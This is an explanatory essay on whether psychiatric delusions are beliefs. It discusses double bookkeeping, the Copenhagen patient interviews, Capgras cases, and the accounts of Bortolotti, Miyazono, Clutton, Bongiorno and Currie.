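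The philosopher Shaun Gallagher compares delusions to plays, dreams and video games, which also take people out of everyday reality for a time. He likens a severe delusion to being in a theatre where the lights do not come back on. He says that people who treat a delusion as a false belief about everyday life "target the wrong world". His view would explain how a man can regard his wife as an impostor and still happily eat the food she gives him, because he eats in everyday reality. It would also explain why some patients can be ironic about their delusions.

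Dutta objects that Gallagher's view needs to explain what makes a patient switch from one reality to the other. Gallagher recommends that researchers find out how often patients switch and under what conditions. Bleuler's patient, who keeps track of the doctor while cursing the shoemaker, raises a further problem because the patient does not seem to be switching at all.

Parnas and colleagues reject comparisons between delusions and fiction, because patients often find the delusional reality truer and more profound than the ordinary one. They think this second reality begins with a disturbance in the basic sense of being a self, so that something in the patient's own mind comes to feel alien. On their account, the patient first becomes certain that something momentous is happening, and only later becomes certain of what it is. They compare this certainty to that of being in pain. In one of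 their examples, a 22-year-old man felt overwhelming happiness at an amusement park, and on the way home it suddenly occurred to him that he was perhaps a saviour. This example fits their theory imperfectly, because the feeling did come first, but "perhaps" does not suggest certainty.

These writers all draw on cases like that of Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who spent thirteen years in asylums. Schreber was convinced that God was turning him into a woman so that he could give birth to a new human race. The superintendent of his asylum wrote that Schreber took his delusions to be unassailable truth and an adequate reason to act. Schreber agreed about the certainty but firmly denied that his delusions affected his behaviour in worldly matters, since they concerned only "God and the beyond". He had good reason to say this, because he was asking a court to restore his legal right to manage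 his own affairs. But he also described standing before a mirror, bare to the waist and wearing jewellery, and seeing a woman's bosom. It looks very much as if he did this because of the delusion.

### Interviews in Copenhagen

Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas later asked patients directly about living in two realities. Stephensen's thesis presents their interviews, which lasted one to four hours, with 25 people treated in and around Copenhagen. Twenty-four had schizophrenia and one had schizotypal disorder, a related condition without lasting psychosis. All but one of the 25 described two realities, and the researchers could not get enough information to classify the remaining person.

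Eighteen of the 24 patients saw the second reality as a deeper or truer dimension, and understood their voices, visions or delusions as messages from it or insights into it. One patient, who knew that other people could not see and hear the same things, said, "I've always lived in two parallel worlds." Another had been convinced that they were Jesus or had been chosen for something great. When asked how they knew this, the patient said, "It is a truth like 'gravity exists.' I just know."

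The other six described a private inner world, more like a daydream that continued on its own. One compared it to a film that kept running during dinner with the family. These six did not report contact with another dimension, and a person can have an absorbing inner world without being delusional. The remaining 18 are therefore more relevant to a theory of delusions than the full group of 24.

Most of the patients had sensed two realities and felt fundamentally different from other people since childhood or early adolescence. The sense of two realities usually outlasted periods of psychosis. One woman could see that it made no sense for her frontal lobes to be made of starlight, but deep down she still felt that they were.

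Most patients kept the two realities apart, and while they did, they usually did not act on their psychotic experiences. In acute episodes the realities collided and became confused. The separation could also be uncertain at other times. A patient who had once felt like an alien from a faraway planet said the dimensions looked so alike that it was impossible to be sure which one you were in.

The study's design made a sense of two realities easy to find. The researchers told participants in the information sheet that they were studying a feeling of being divided between a private and a shared world, though they added that people could take part without recognizing this feeling. The first topic in the interview guide was an explicit feeling of living in two worlds. The interviewers asked for detailed descriptions and did not accept a bare yes or no. But the study had no comparison group, and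 many people without schizophrenia would probably say that they have an inner world they cannot share, or that they are in touch with something beyond the physical world. We cannot tell from these interviews how different the patients' answers were from those such people would give.

The researchers also excluded people who were acutely ill or agitated, sentenced by a court to psychiatric treatment, or being treated under coercion. The long interviews make this understandable, but the excluded patients may be the most likely to act on their delusions. Many of the acutely admitted patients in the London study said they had acted on their main delusion. The two results are compatible, since Parnas and colleagues accept that patients may act on their delusions in acute psychosis. A delusion might guide a person's actions during a crisis and lose most of its influence afterwards. If so, double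 bookkeeping gives some reason to doubt that stable patients believe their delusions, but much less reason to doubt that acutely ill patients do.

### Other evidence

Feyaerts and colleagues, in *Uncovering the realities of delusional experience in schizophrenia* (2021), interviewed 18 adults in Belgium who had schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses and had had delusions at least a year earlier. They were often aware, at least implicitly, of a difference between delusional and ordinary reality. Delusional reality felt less real than ordinary life to some and more real to others. Sass argued in 2014 that both realities come to seem unreal and can therefore coexist, but Stephensen objected that this does not match what patients say. The Belgian results suggest that neither description fits everyone. However, people looking back on a psychotic episode may draw a sharper line between the two realities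 than they did at the time.

Nilsson, Nordgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia*, tested whether a disturbed sense of self is linked to poor insight in 67 patients who were not acutely ill. They reasoned that people whose sense of self has changed would find it hard to see their experiences as symptoms of an illness. On a checklist of 57 unusual experiences of the self (self-disorders), such as thoughts that feel as if they belong to nobody, the 46 patients with poor insight scored 22.4 on average, compared with 16.9 for the 21 with good insight. The two groups did not differ significantly in the severity of their other symptoms. This fits the theory, but self-disorders explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in insight. The researchers did not measure double bookkeeping, and only suggest that it may help to explain the result.

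Parnas and colleagues think that double bookkeeping is characteristic of the schizophrenia spectrum and contrast it with delusional disorder, in which people have lasting delusions but few other psychotic symptoms. They describe a 50-year-old woman with delusional disorder who thought her tap water was toxic. She wrote to one authority after another and came to suspect a conspiracy between her doctor, the water inspectors and the mayor. A man with schizophrenia had a similar idea about his water, but he complained to nobody and stored the water in special containers in "fresh air" before drinking it or cooking with it. Parnas and colleagues take this as a sign that his delusion did not concern the shared world. But he was treating real water because he thought it was dangerous, so his delusion did guide his actions.

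In *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026) looked for double bookkeeping in 46 classic case reports of delusional disorder and found it in only one. They think psychiatrists today would probably place that patient on the schizophrenia spectrum. In the other cases, patients looked for proof of their delusions in the shared world and tried to convince other people. The researchers acknowledge that old case reports are limited evidence. Some of the reports also date from before 1911, when Bleuler introduced the term "double bookkeeping", and their authors chose the cases to show that delusional disorder was different from schizophrenia.

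*Changes of intuition in paranoid personality disorder* (2024) suggests that double bookkeeping also occurs in people with a paranoid personality, who may keep their convictions while adapting their behavior to the situation. This helps them avoid conflict. But a person can hide a conviction at work without sensing a second reality. The example therefore counts against the claim that only people with schizophrenia show a mismatch between conviction and behavior, but it is little help in understanding the sense of two realities.

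### Porcher's argument from experience

Porcher sets out two arguments from double bookkeeping against doxasticism. One is the familiar argument from action, which Porcher finds inconclusive. The other is about how delusions feel:

1. There is something it is like to believe something.
2. Delusions that involve double bookkeeping do not feel like that.
3. So these delusions are not beliefs.

Porcher supports the claim about how delusions feel by citing the way patients hedge when they describe them. The mathematician John Nash said his delusions were "kind of like a dream". The Capgras patient who claimed to have two families said he felt he was "concocting a story" when he talked about them. In a summary of an earlier paper, Porcher calls this argument more forceful than the one about action, but still inconclusive.

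Believing probably has no characteristic feeling. Most people believe that Paris is in France and feel nothing in particular about it. If beliefs can come with many feelings or none, a delusion could feel unusual and still be a belief. Patients' descriptions of their delusions also vary widely, from a dream to a truth as certain as gravity. When patients hedge, it may only be because the experience is hard to put into words. And if delusional certainty is like the certainty of having a toothache, that does not count against delusions being beliefs, because people with a toothache believe that they have one.

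### Two sets of beliefs, or beliefs about something else

A doxasticist can accept that patients live in two realities and reply that they have beliefs about both. In one version of this reply, the patient has two fairly coherent sets of beliefs that guide him at different times. The man on the open ward would then believe that CIA agents were outside, but rely on his ordinary beliefs about the kiosk when he wanted ice cream.

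Parnas and colleagues answer that double bookkeeping differs from ordinary inconsistency. Someone who supports both equal redistribution of wealth and unrestricted capitalism still accepts the usual rules of reasoning, and could presumably be brought to see the conflict. The patients Parnas and colleagues studied did not usually feel that the two realities conflicted. This is a real difference, although people may also feel no conflict between beliefs that they never consider together. A doxasticist also has to answer Dutta's question about switching, by explaining why the man switched to his ordinary beliefs just when his life was supposedly in danger.

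The other version is that delusions are beliefs about a different subject. One of the Copenhagen patients thought that voices and visions came from an "astral dimension". This sounds like a belief about the astral dimension, and it does not contradict the patient's beliefs about ordinary objects. Gallagher's comparison with theatre also fits this reply, because someone watching *Hamlet* can believe that, in the play, Hamlet kills Polonius. If a delusion concerns another reality, we also should not expect it to affect everyday conduct much. Religious people often have convictions about heaven that rarely affect everyday activities such as shopping. However, some philosophers doubt that attitudes so closely tied to particular settings are beliefs.

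This works well for Schreber's rays from God but less well for CIA agents outside a hospital, because the CIA and the hospital are both part of the shared world. If the man meant agents in another reality, his words did not mean what they seemed to mean. Parnas and colleagues do not report asking him whether a nurse would see the agents or a camera would record them. If he had said yes, he would have been making a claim about the shared world, and his walk to the kiosk would still need explaining. If he had said no, the walk would make sense, but it would be much less clear what he believed.

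Some patients seem to treat ordinary evidence as irrelevant to their delusion at some times and relevant at others. Stephensen discusses Madeleine, a patient of the French psychiatrist Pierre Janet, who believed that God was lifting her off the ground. When Janet pointed out that she was standing on tiptoe, she found it absurd to measure a miracle in millimetres, as if the miracle were not a claim about her height. But when he wanted to weigh her, she asked him to prove that divine powers had not tampered with the scale. Someone who thought that weight was irrelevant would have had no need to question the scale. *The concept of the schizophrenic lifeworld revisited* (2025) makes a related objection to the idea of a separate private world, arguing that the private world always remains bound up with the shared one.

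### Why Capgras after a brain injury is different

Most of the evidence for a second reality comes from people with schizophrenia. The Copenhagen study excluded people with organic brain disorders, and its participants typically described a sense of doubleness that had developed over years and affected how they experienced themselves, other people and the world. A man who develops Capgras after a stroke may have had no such history. His delusion can be confined to his wife, and it has a much more specific starting point in the missing bodily response to her face.

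The content also differs. The man's claim that an impostor has replaced his wife requires only one reality, in which she used to live with him and now someone else does. Gallagher's view may explain how the man can eat the impostor's food, but the man has not said that he lives in two worlds. The man with two families, whom Porcher discusses in connection with Gallagher's view, developed his delusions after a head injury. He described a duplicate house and family in the ordinary world. To explain why he found his own story unbelievable, we need only suppose that he could still judge what was plausible.

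The account may apply better to Capgras in schizophrenia. Most of the Capgras patients in Currell and colleagues' London records had other delusions too, and some may have thought of the impostor as part of a larger hidden reality. Researchers could ask patients with each kind of Capgras whether the missing relative is somewhere they could travel to.

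## The case that delusions are beliefs

Lisa Bortolotti made the best-known case for doxasticism in a 2009 book, *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*. Bortolotti grants that people with delusions often ignore evidence, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they say, and replies that everyone else does too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Critics of doxasticism say that a belief must fit with the person's other beliefs, have the support of evidence, and guide action.
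2. Many everyday convictions fail one or more of these demands.
3. We still count these convictions as beliefs.
4. So a state can fail the demands and be a belief.
5. So the irrationality of delusions does not show that they are not beliefs.

Bortolotti finds every kind of irrationality in ordinary beliefs. Some people who trust science are also superstitious. People keep racial prejudices and flattering opinions of themselves despite good evidence against them, and hypocrites do not do what they say everyone should. Bortolotti argues that it would be a double standard to excuse these failures in ordinary beliefs but require delusions to be fully rational to count as beliefs. Radden (2010), in a review of *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, agrees that critics have exaggerated how rational ordinary beliefs are.

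### Two comparisons

LU, who said she was dead, accepted that dead people do not move or talk and that she was doing both. Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, compares her to people who accept a scientific picture of the world but also believe in magic. An engineer might think that her lucky socks help her football team win, admit that socks cannot affect a match, and still wear them on Saturday. Both women can see that their two views conflict, and they keep both, at least for a while. If the engineer believes in her socks, the contradiction alone cannot rule out that LU believes she is dead. LU's conflict is much more obvious, though, since she could refute her claim just by speaking.

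The other comparison is with ordinary beliefs that people fail to act on. Some patients accuse nurses of poisoning their food and then eat it. Bortolotti compares them to people who say that sex without a condom can lead to HIV infection but admit that they do not use condoms. Nobody concludes that these people don't believe in the danger.

The condom example differs from the case of a patient who eats food she thinks is poisoned, because the risks are unequal. A single occasion of unprotected sex rarely leads to infection, so someone who fully believes in the risk may still take it for pleasure or to avoid an awkward conversation. The patient believes there is poison on her plate, so she is risking much more for a hospital lunch. *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bortolotti, 2011), a reply to critics of the book, mentions depression and conflicting attitudes among the things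 that might stop such a patient from acting on her belief. A severely depressed patient might not care whether the food killed her, but this explanation depends on facts about the patient that the condom example does not supply.

### Bortolotti's standards for belief

In place of the strict demands, Bortolotti proposes four looser ones, which Bongiorno lists:

- A belief has some inferential links to the person's other mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
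- It shows some sensitivity to evidence and argument.
- It can show in behaviour, but need not.
- The person can acknowledge it as their own and endorse it, which means defending it with reasons that they count as good.

The demand for reasons applies only to the kind of belief that people can deliberate about. A dog that chases a squirrel up an oak can therefore believe that the squirrel is in the tree.

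Many delusions meet these standards easily. Radden notes that people with paranoid delusions often support them so carefully that clinicians remark on the delusions' coherence. There is also some evidence that patients can respond to argument. Robert Chapman, who had been afraid to check his delusions against reality, later designed a "four-step system" for questioning, recognizing, arguing against and replacing them.

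Bortolotti puts the most weight on endorsement. People build the beliefs they endorse into a story about their lives, and that story guides what they do. A delusion can become so central to the story that giving it up threatens the person's sense of who they are, which may be one reason delusions are hard to abandon.

Some delusional states do not meet the standards for belief. Bortolotti does not count delusional moods or "inserted" thoughts as beliefs. Patients experience inserted thoughts as someone else's and do not endorse them, though they may still believe that someone else put the thoughts there. Delusions that a patient endorses only weakly are borderline cases. Some people with advanced dementia may have lost too much memory to make a delusion part of any story about themselves.

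### Objections and replies

Barrett and Wright (2014), in another review of *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, object that delusions and many beliefs could both be irrational without delusions being beliefs. Bats and many birds fly, but bats are not birds. The five-step argument above avoids this mistake because its conclusion is only that irrationality does not disqualify delusions from being beliefs. This leaves open whether they are beliefs, and Miyazono and Bortolotti agree that answering an objection to doxasticism does not prove it.

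They therefore also offer some positive reasons. One patient, LA-O, denied that her left hand was hers. If asked whether she believed this or was only imagining it, she would surely say she believed it. Psychiatrists who know their patients well also describe them as believing their delusions. If LA-O were only imagining that the hand was someone else's, it is unclear why this would be a symptom, since healthy people can imagine much stranger things.

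Miyazono and Bortolotti add that doxasticism helps distinguish delusions from obsessive thoughts. A person with obsessive thoughts about germs is usually more aware that the thoughts are strange than a person with delusions is. This reason is weaker than the others, because some people with delusions also say that their story sounds unbelievable. The reason from illness is not decisive either, since imagining something without being able to tell that one is imagining it could also be a symptom. But together these reasons put the burden of proof on those who deny that LA-O believes what she says.

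Tumulty (2012) accepts that delusions resemble everyday irrational states but suggests that neither kind of state is really a belief. On this view, the engineer does not quite believe in her lucky socks, and LU does not quite believe that she is dead. Tumulty thinks that when we credit people with beliefs, we also encourage them to reason and act accordingly, so it is a mistake to separate belief from rational standards. Bortolotti replies that such encouragement sometimes works on people with delusions and sometimes fails on people without them.

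Tumulty's view also has a drawback. If prejudice is not belief, we can no longer explain a landlord's refusal to let a flat to a black family by saying that he believes they will not pay. Noordhof argues that we use the word "belief" for the most general kind of state about the world on which people act, and that restricting it to the more rational of these states needs justification.

Critics can also accept that ordinary irrational states are beliefs but argue that delusions are too irrational to count. People can ignore a good deal of evidence and still believe something, but perhaps they cannot ignore all of it. Bongiorno describes Bortolotti's method as finding, for each delusion, an ordinary belief that is irrational in the same way, if not to the same degree. This does not rule out a degree of irrationality beyond which a state is no longer a belief, with delusions above it and ordinary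 beliefs below. The man who was sure of his wife's infidelity because the fifth lamp-post on the left was unlit seems far more irrational than a husband who reads too much into his wife working late.

Bortolotti answers that no level of rationality separates beliefs from other states. But the second of Bortolotti's standards requires some sensitivity to evidence, so a delusion that nothing could weaken would fail it. Bortolotti thinks changing a patient's mind is usually slow and difficult but not impossible, so most delusions would meet the standard. The evidence from therapy supports this only weakly, because conviction can fall for reasons other than evidence, such as reduced anxiety. A doxasticist could also drop this standard, as Noordhof does by treating influence on action as the main mark of belief.

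Schwitzgebel concludes from such differences of degree that some delusions are partly beliefs. Bortolotti finds this plausible but prefers a yes-or-no notion of belief, because the law and medical practice connect belief with autonomy and responsibility. This is a practical reason to draw a line, but it does not show where the line should be. Bortolotti allows that autonomy, too, might come in degrees.

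Bortolotti's standards might also be so loose that almost any state would count as a belief. Noordhof objects that they leave unclear when we may credit someone with a belief and what should follow if we do. Suppose a scientist adopts a hypothesis in order to test it. She draws conclusions from it, looks for evidence against it, designs experiments around it, and can say why it is worth testing. She comes close to meeting all four standards, but she does not believe the hypothesis, because she has not decided whether it is true. She fails to meet them only if endorsing a claim means defending it as true. The standards must therefore rely mainly on endorsement to separate beliefs from other states.

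In *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions*, Murphy (2012) raises a similar challenge, that imaginings can also drive behaviour. Bortolotti replies that a person who imagines aliens chasing her may flinch, as people do at a film, but the effect does not last much longer than the film. People with persecutory delusions, by contrast, may move house several times, change jobs, or cut off their families to protect them. This is a good reason to say that such people have beliefs, but it doesn't help with a patient whose delusion has few effects beyond what he says. For him, Bortolotti has to rely on endorsement and on explanations of why he does not act.

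Jakob Hohwy and Vivek Rajan compare delusions to perceptual illusions, which can persist after people learn the truth. They argue that people with delusions may reason perfectly well from faulty perceptions. Bortolotti replies that this would not stop delusions from being beliefs, because people often form beliefs from misleading perceptions. A driver who sees a mirage, for example, may believe there is water on the road. The comparison with illusions therefore mainly challenges the two-factor theory of how delusions form.

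### The continuity thesis

Bortolotti also defends the continuity thesis, which holds that in their relation to evidence, fit with other beliefs and guidance of action, delusions differ from everyday irrational beliefs only in degree. Delusions typically fall short in more of these respects, or fall further short. The harm they do to a person's well-being and social life sets them apart.

Some of the evidence comes from people without delusions. Jealousy and suspicion are common, and a delusion of jealousy can sound so ordinary that clinicians have to look for other symptoms to diagnose it. In questionnaires, people with no psychiatric diagnosis report milder versions of delusional ideas, such as a feeling that others are dropping hints about them. The psychologist Stanley Rachman described people without mental illness who defended cognitive illusions as true even after researchers told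 them the illusions were false.

*Integrating Non-Psychiatric Models of Delusion-Like Beliefs into Forensic Psychiatric Assessment* (2019) argues that psychiatrists need a way to describe convictions that fall between delusional and normal. The internet has made fringe ideas much easier to share, and it is often unclear when they should count as delusions. The article recommends measuring an idea's severity and the reasoning biases behind it, instead of sorting every conviction into one category or the other.

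This evidence is limited because a person who says on a questionnaire that colleagues are dropping hints may be right, or may have had only a passing suspicion. Barrett and Wright also complain that Bortolotti places delusions towards the "very irrational" end of a scale without saying how to measure irrationality. It is unclear, for example, whether a man who ignores all evidence but acts consistently is more irrational than one who weighs evidence fairly well but never acts on his conclusions.

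Murphy thinks that we call something a delusion when our everyday ways of explaining beliefs can't account for it. We can understand why a proud man deceives himself about his talents, or why someone shares the myths of his culture, but not why a man thinks an impostor has replaced his wife. Bortolotti answers that many delusions, such as those of jealousy, are easy to understand, and that people often defend even the strange ones in familiar ways. A woman who thinks that President Obama secretly loves her may try to persuade her friends by saying that he noticed her at a demonstration. This is an understandable way to defend the idea, but it doesn't explain why she adopted it.

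Doxasticists do not need the continuity thesis. Bongiorno borrows an example from Neil Levy and Eric Mandelbaum in which a brick falls on a man's head and causes him to believe that there are only ten planets in the universe. Ordinary beliefs do not start this way, but the man's state could still be a belief. Likewise, delusions could have unique causes, or resist evidence in a unique way, and still be beliefs. Continuity would also not be enough to establish doxasticism. Water cools gradually but still turns into ice, so a gradual scale from suspicion to delusion would not show that delusions are beliefs.

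### Miyazono: malfunctioning beliefs

Bongiorno thinks Bortolotti shows that we can reasonably call delusions beliefs, but that she does not explain why a belief would behave as a delusion does. Several other philosophers who hold that delusions are beliefs start from a theory of what beliefs are.

Miyazono's *Delusions and Beliefs* (2019) develops the comparison with failing kidneys into a full theory, in which a delusion is still a belief just as a diseased heart is still a heart. Miyazono and Bortolotti borrow Frank Ramsey's description of a belief as a "map of neighbouring space by which we steer" to explain that beliefs are supposed to represent the world more or less accurately and to guide action.

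Individual beliefs, such as the belief that the bus is late, did not evolve by natural selection as hearts did. Miyazono and Bortolotti therefore assign functions to the mechanisms that produce beliefs and to those that use them, for example in planning. If the same mechanisms produce and use delusions, then delusions are beliefs, however badly those mechanisms are working.

Miyazono and Bortolotti think the same mechanisms very probably produce delusions and ordinary beliefs. People normally form beliefs in response to what they experience, and Capgras patients seem to form theirs in response to the absence of their usual reaction to a familiar face. For schizophrenia, they cite the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur, who proposed that disturbed dopamine signalling makes trivial events seem important and that patients adopt delusions to explain why.

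They offer no comparable evidence about the mechanisms that use beliefs, and the doubt about the man who lives calmly with his wife's supposed impostor concerns those mechanisms. His failure to search for his wife would not refute the theory, because a malfunction could explain it. But the theory would be wrong about him if his idea of an impostor came from the mechanisms that produce imaginings, or if it never reached the mechanisms that use beliefs. Nobody yet knows how to identify these mechanisms well enough to check.

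Noordhof points out that a faulty belief-producing mechanism might produce something other than a faulty belief. A broken oven may turn a loaf into charcoal, which is no longer bread. Ohlhorst, in *Delusions & Beliefs: a knowledge-first approach* (2022), objects that evolution does not always favour accuracy. An unrealistically hopeful belief may do its biological job by helping someone recover from an illness, even though the evidence does not support it. Ohlhorst would keep the idea of malfunction but define belief as an attempt at knowledge, so that delusions are attempts that fail especially badly.

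If Maher was right that patients reason normally about strange experiences, the mechanism that produces their delusions may be working properly. Delusions could then still be beliefs on Miyazono's theory, but not necessarily malfunctioning ones. Bortolotti (2022), in *Are delusions pathological beliefs?*, also questions Miyazono's view that pathological delusions are both harmful and malfunctioning.

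### Clutton: a feeling of assent

In *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, Peter Clutton defines a belief as a disposition to feel inner assent to a claim, as people do when they consider the claim that snow is white. On this definition, people keep their beliefs while they sleep. Clutton uses evidence from clinical interviews and cognitive science to argue that patients feel this assent to their delusions.

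In an earlier thesis, Clutton (2015) explains why another defence seemed necessary. Scientists who study delusions treat them as real states with causes they can investigate. Clutton thinks defences based on interpretivism or dispositions make belief depend too much on how we describe people, and so fail to support the scientists' view.

On this definition, a patient's inaction doesn't count against belief, but evidence that the patient feels no assent would. John Nash compared his delusions to a dream, which might be such evidence, although dreamers often seem to accept what they dream. The definition also needs to say how stable the disposition must be, since a patient might assent in the morning and not in the afternoon. Many writers think that psychosis changes a person's whole experience of the world. Clutton replies that patients may go through such a change and still assent to their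 delusions in the usual way.

Noordhof doubts that we can separate assent from its usual effects. A person who feels convinced that the bridge under her feet is about to collapse should at least become anxious and walk faster. If she strolls on happily, we may wonder whether she really feels convinced. Clutton can insist that she does, but then the only evidence is her report. Some anti-doxasticists think that people with delusions misreport their states of mind.

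### Bongiorno: believing as a reflex

Most people assume that they can consider a claim first and decide later whether to believe it. According to the Spinozan theory, named after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, we automatically believe every claim that we consider, and can reject it only afterwards, with mental effort. Bongiorno does not try to prove this theory, but argues that it would make doxasticism almost unavoidable:

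1. If a person considers a claim, they believe it.
2. Having a delusion involves considering a claim.
3. So having a delusion involves believing it.

In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1990), people read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", and learned shortly afterwards whether each was true or false. Having to listen for a tone on some trials made them worse at remembering that false definitions were false but did not affect their memory of the true ones. In a later experiment, people read crime reports with the false statements printed in red and then recommended prison sentences. Those who had to search for digits while reading recommended sentences about twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound less serious. These distracted readers seem to have used statements that were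 marked as false.

Bongiorno suggests that people with delusions are in a similar position, because strange and distressing experiences use up the effort they would need to reject an idea. Patients with persecutory delusions were slow to name the colour of words like "spy", which suggests that the meaning of the words distracted them. J.K., who said she was dead, was slow to name the colour of words about death until she recovered. On this theory, people can also hold contradictory beliefs in separate parts of the mind, which could explain double bookkeeping.

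A psychiatrist who hears "I am dead" does not go on believing that she herself has died. Bongiorno's explanation is that the psychiatrist has the mental resources to reject the idea at once. Patients who hear that they are alive can believe it for a moment, but the strange experience keeps returning and brings the delusion back.

It is harder to explain why an overloaded patient does not believe every odd idea he comes across. A Capgras patient may be overloaded mainly when he sees his wife, and he thinks about little else then. Cotard patients seem to find everything unfamiliar, so Bongiorno accepts that they may have many other bizarre beliefs that never affect what they do or say. This protects the theory, but it credits patients with beliefs that nobody has detected.

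A clear case of someone considering a claim without believing it would refute the Spinozan theory, and with it this defence of doxasticism. Several experiments have already cast doubt on the theory. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder (2019) ran studies similar to Gilbert's and got very different results. Tobias Richter and colleagues (2009) found that distraction impaired memory for false statements on subjects people knew little about, but not for ones that contradicted firm knowledge, such as "soft soap is edible". A man's claim that the woman in his kitchen is not his wife contradicts some of his firmest knowledge, so these results suggest he should be able to reject it even under strain. Bongiorno can point to other studies in which repeating a false statement made people more inclined to accept it, whatever they already knew.

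Even if the Spinozan theory is true, it makes doxasticism a less interesting claim. A man who merely imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife would also believe it, at least until he rejected the idea, and so would anyone who heard his story. We would still have to explain why a man with the delusion keeps the belief when other people drop it within moments.

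## The view that delusions are imaginings mistaken for beliefs

A person can imagine something without believing it, unless the Spinozan theory is right. The philosopher Gregory Currie uses the difference between imagining and believing to explain delusions. On his account, a man with Capgras only imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife, but he does not notice that he is imagining it, so he thinks he believes it. Currie proposed this in 2000 and developed it with Jon Jureidini in 2001 and with Ian Ravenscroft in 2002. Philosophers call it the metacognitive account because the patient's mistake is about his own mind.

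### How imagining differs from believing

This kind of imagining need not involve mental pictures. A person can imagine that the government has fallen without visualizing anything, and could believe the same thing. The table compares three states on four points: belief, imagination, and the Capgras delusion of a husband who lives calmly with the supposed impostor.

| | Belief | Imagination | The husband's delusion |
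|---|---|---|---|
| Response to evidence | Good evidence against it should weaken it | Evidence against it usually doesn't matter | It survives what his friends tell him |
| Consistency with other beliefs | A known conflict puts pressure on the person to give something up | It can exist alongside beliefs that contradict it | He calls her a stranger but relies on her as his wife |
| Guidance of action | It guides action wherever it is relevant | It guides action mainly within a game or performance | He talks about the impostor but does not look for his wife |
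| Control by the will | People cannot adopt or drop it at will | People can usually start and stop at will | He cannot simply stop |

On the last point, Wilkinson (2013), in *Beyond Believing Badly*, observes that nobody could believe that Wilkinson is ten feet tall, even if paid a million pounds, but anyone could imagine it. The husband's delusion resembles imagination in every respect except control, so Currie has to explain why the husband cannot stop imagining it.

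The contrasts are less sharp than they appear in the table. Noordhof (2024), in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, gives the example of someone who comes home late at night and spontaneously imagines a man lurking in the dark. The person doesn't decide to imagine this, but Noordhof still counts it as something people do, not something that happens to them. Imagining can also cause strong feelings. It is upsetting to imagine that a friend has had a serious accident, while supposing it for the sake of argument need not be. This is awkward for Currie, because a husband who vividly imagined that his wife had vanished might well feel some alarm. His calm is therefore puzzling whether he believes she has vanished or only imagines it.

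### How an imagining could pass for a belief

According to Wilkinson, Currie denies that delusions are beliefs because of their familiar failings with respect to evidence, reasoning, feeling and action. All of these failings are normal for imaginings. Currie and Jureidini wrote of imaginings that it is "of their nature to co-exist with the beliefs they contradict". Currie and Ravenscroft explained that such beliefs move into the background while a person imagines and are available again afterwards. For example, a woman absorbed in a novel about a German invasion of Britain does not have to revise what she knows about the war.

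In *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations*, Currie (2000) draws on the psychologist Chris Frith to explain why patients nevertheless say they believe their delusions. Frith argued that a loss of the sense of agency, the sense of being the author of one's actions, is central to schizophrenia. Theories of this kind start from how the brain tracks movement. When people move their eyes, the image on the retina shifts, but the world seems to stay still because the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict the shift. When they press on an eye with a finger, the brain sends no such command, and the world seems to tilt.

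A failure in this self-monitoring could make a person's own movement feel like someone else's. *Self-Monitoring and Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Schizophrenia* describes this account as a central model for three symptoms: the conviction that others control one's actions, the conviction that others have put thoughts into one's mind, and hearing voices. Currie extends the idea to imagination, writing that the patient "fails to monitor the self-generatedness of her imagining" (quoted in Noordhof). If she imagines a voice or a plot without recognizing the imagining as her own act, she may think she hears the voice or believes in the plot.

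Suppose a man with schizophrenia looks at his wife and does not feel the usual familiarity. This prompts him to imagine that another woman has taken her place. Many people could have such a thought after a bad quarrel and would recognize that they had made it up. But his brain does not register that he produced the thought, so it seems to come from what he sees, as a belief would. He concludes that he believes it, and sincerely says so when a psychiatrist asks.

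But he is only imagining it, and he has never stopped believing that the woman is his wife. So he eats the supper she has cooked and does not call the police. When the psychiatrist points out that her ring has his wife's initials in it, he goes on imagining, just as someone can go on daydreaming about the beach while it rains. As Tumulty explains in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, on this account the man's only improper belief is about the kind of attitude he has, not about his wife.

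Currie's account uses a single hypothesis to explain the patient's sincerity, his inaction, his resistance to evidence and the delusion's poor fit with his other beliefs. A doxasticist usually needs a separate explanation for each. However, Wilkinson doubts that all of Currie's reasons count against belief, and compares believing to chess. Leaving a queen where the opponent can take it is a bad move, but moving a bishop like a rook is not a chess move at all. Wilkinson thinks that a belief formed on poor evidence, or kept against good evidence, is like the bad move and is still a belief, and that only a failure to have the right effects could show that a state is not a belief. If Wilkinson is right, Currie's case depends mainly on patients who do not act on their delusions.

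### Why the patient would make this mistake

It is not obvious that the brain monitors thoughts as it monitors eye movements, since imagining something involves no command to a muscle. *Reconciling competing mechanisms posited to underlie auditory verbal hallucinations* gives some support to the idea that it does, at least in the case of hearing voices. It proposes that a sense of agency for the act of imagining is the key to distinguishing different forms of hearing voices. This proposal concerns imaginings that people mistake for perceptions, and does not show that people also mistake imaginings for beliefs.

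Another problem is that if a patient has no sense of having produced a thought, we might expect it to seem like someone else's, as in thought insertion, yet the husband regards the idea of an impostor as his own. Noordhof suggests that Currie and Jureidini have a subtler failure in mind, in which the patient's experience is enough to prompt an imagining but too weak to support a belief, and he does not notice how much he has added to it himself. But a person who overestimates what his experience supports might form a badly supported belief instead. Noordhof finds it unclear why the failure would give the patient a false belief about his own mind rather than one about his wife.

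The mistake also depends on how people normally know what they believe. Miyazono (2019), in *How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination*, considers the theory that they find out by watching their own behaviour, so that someone who stays away from the library may conclude that she believes it is closed. On this theory, a Capgras patient who behaves as if he were only imagining an impostor should conclude that he is imagining it, but he calls it a belief. On Currie's account, as Tumulty describes it, patients make the mistake partly because the imagining motivates them as a belief would, but this cannot explain the mistake in patients who don't act on their delusions.

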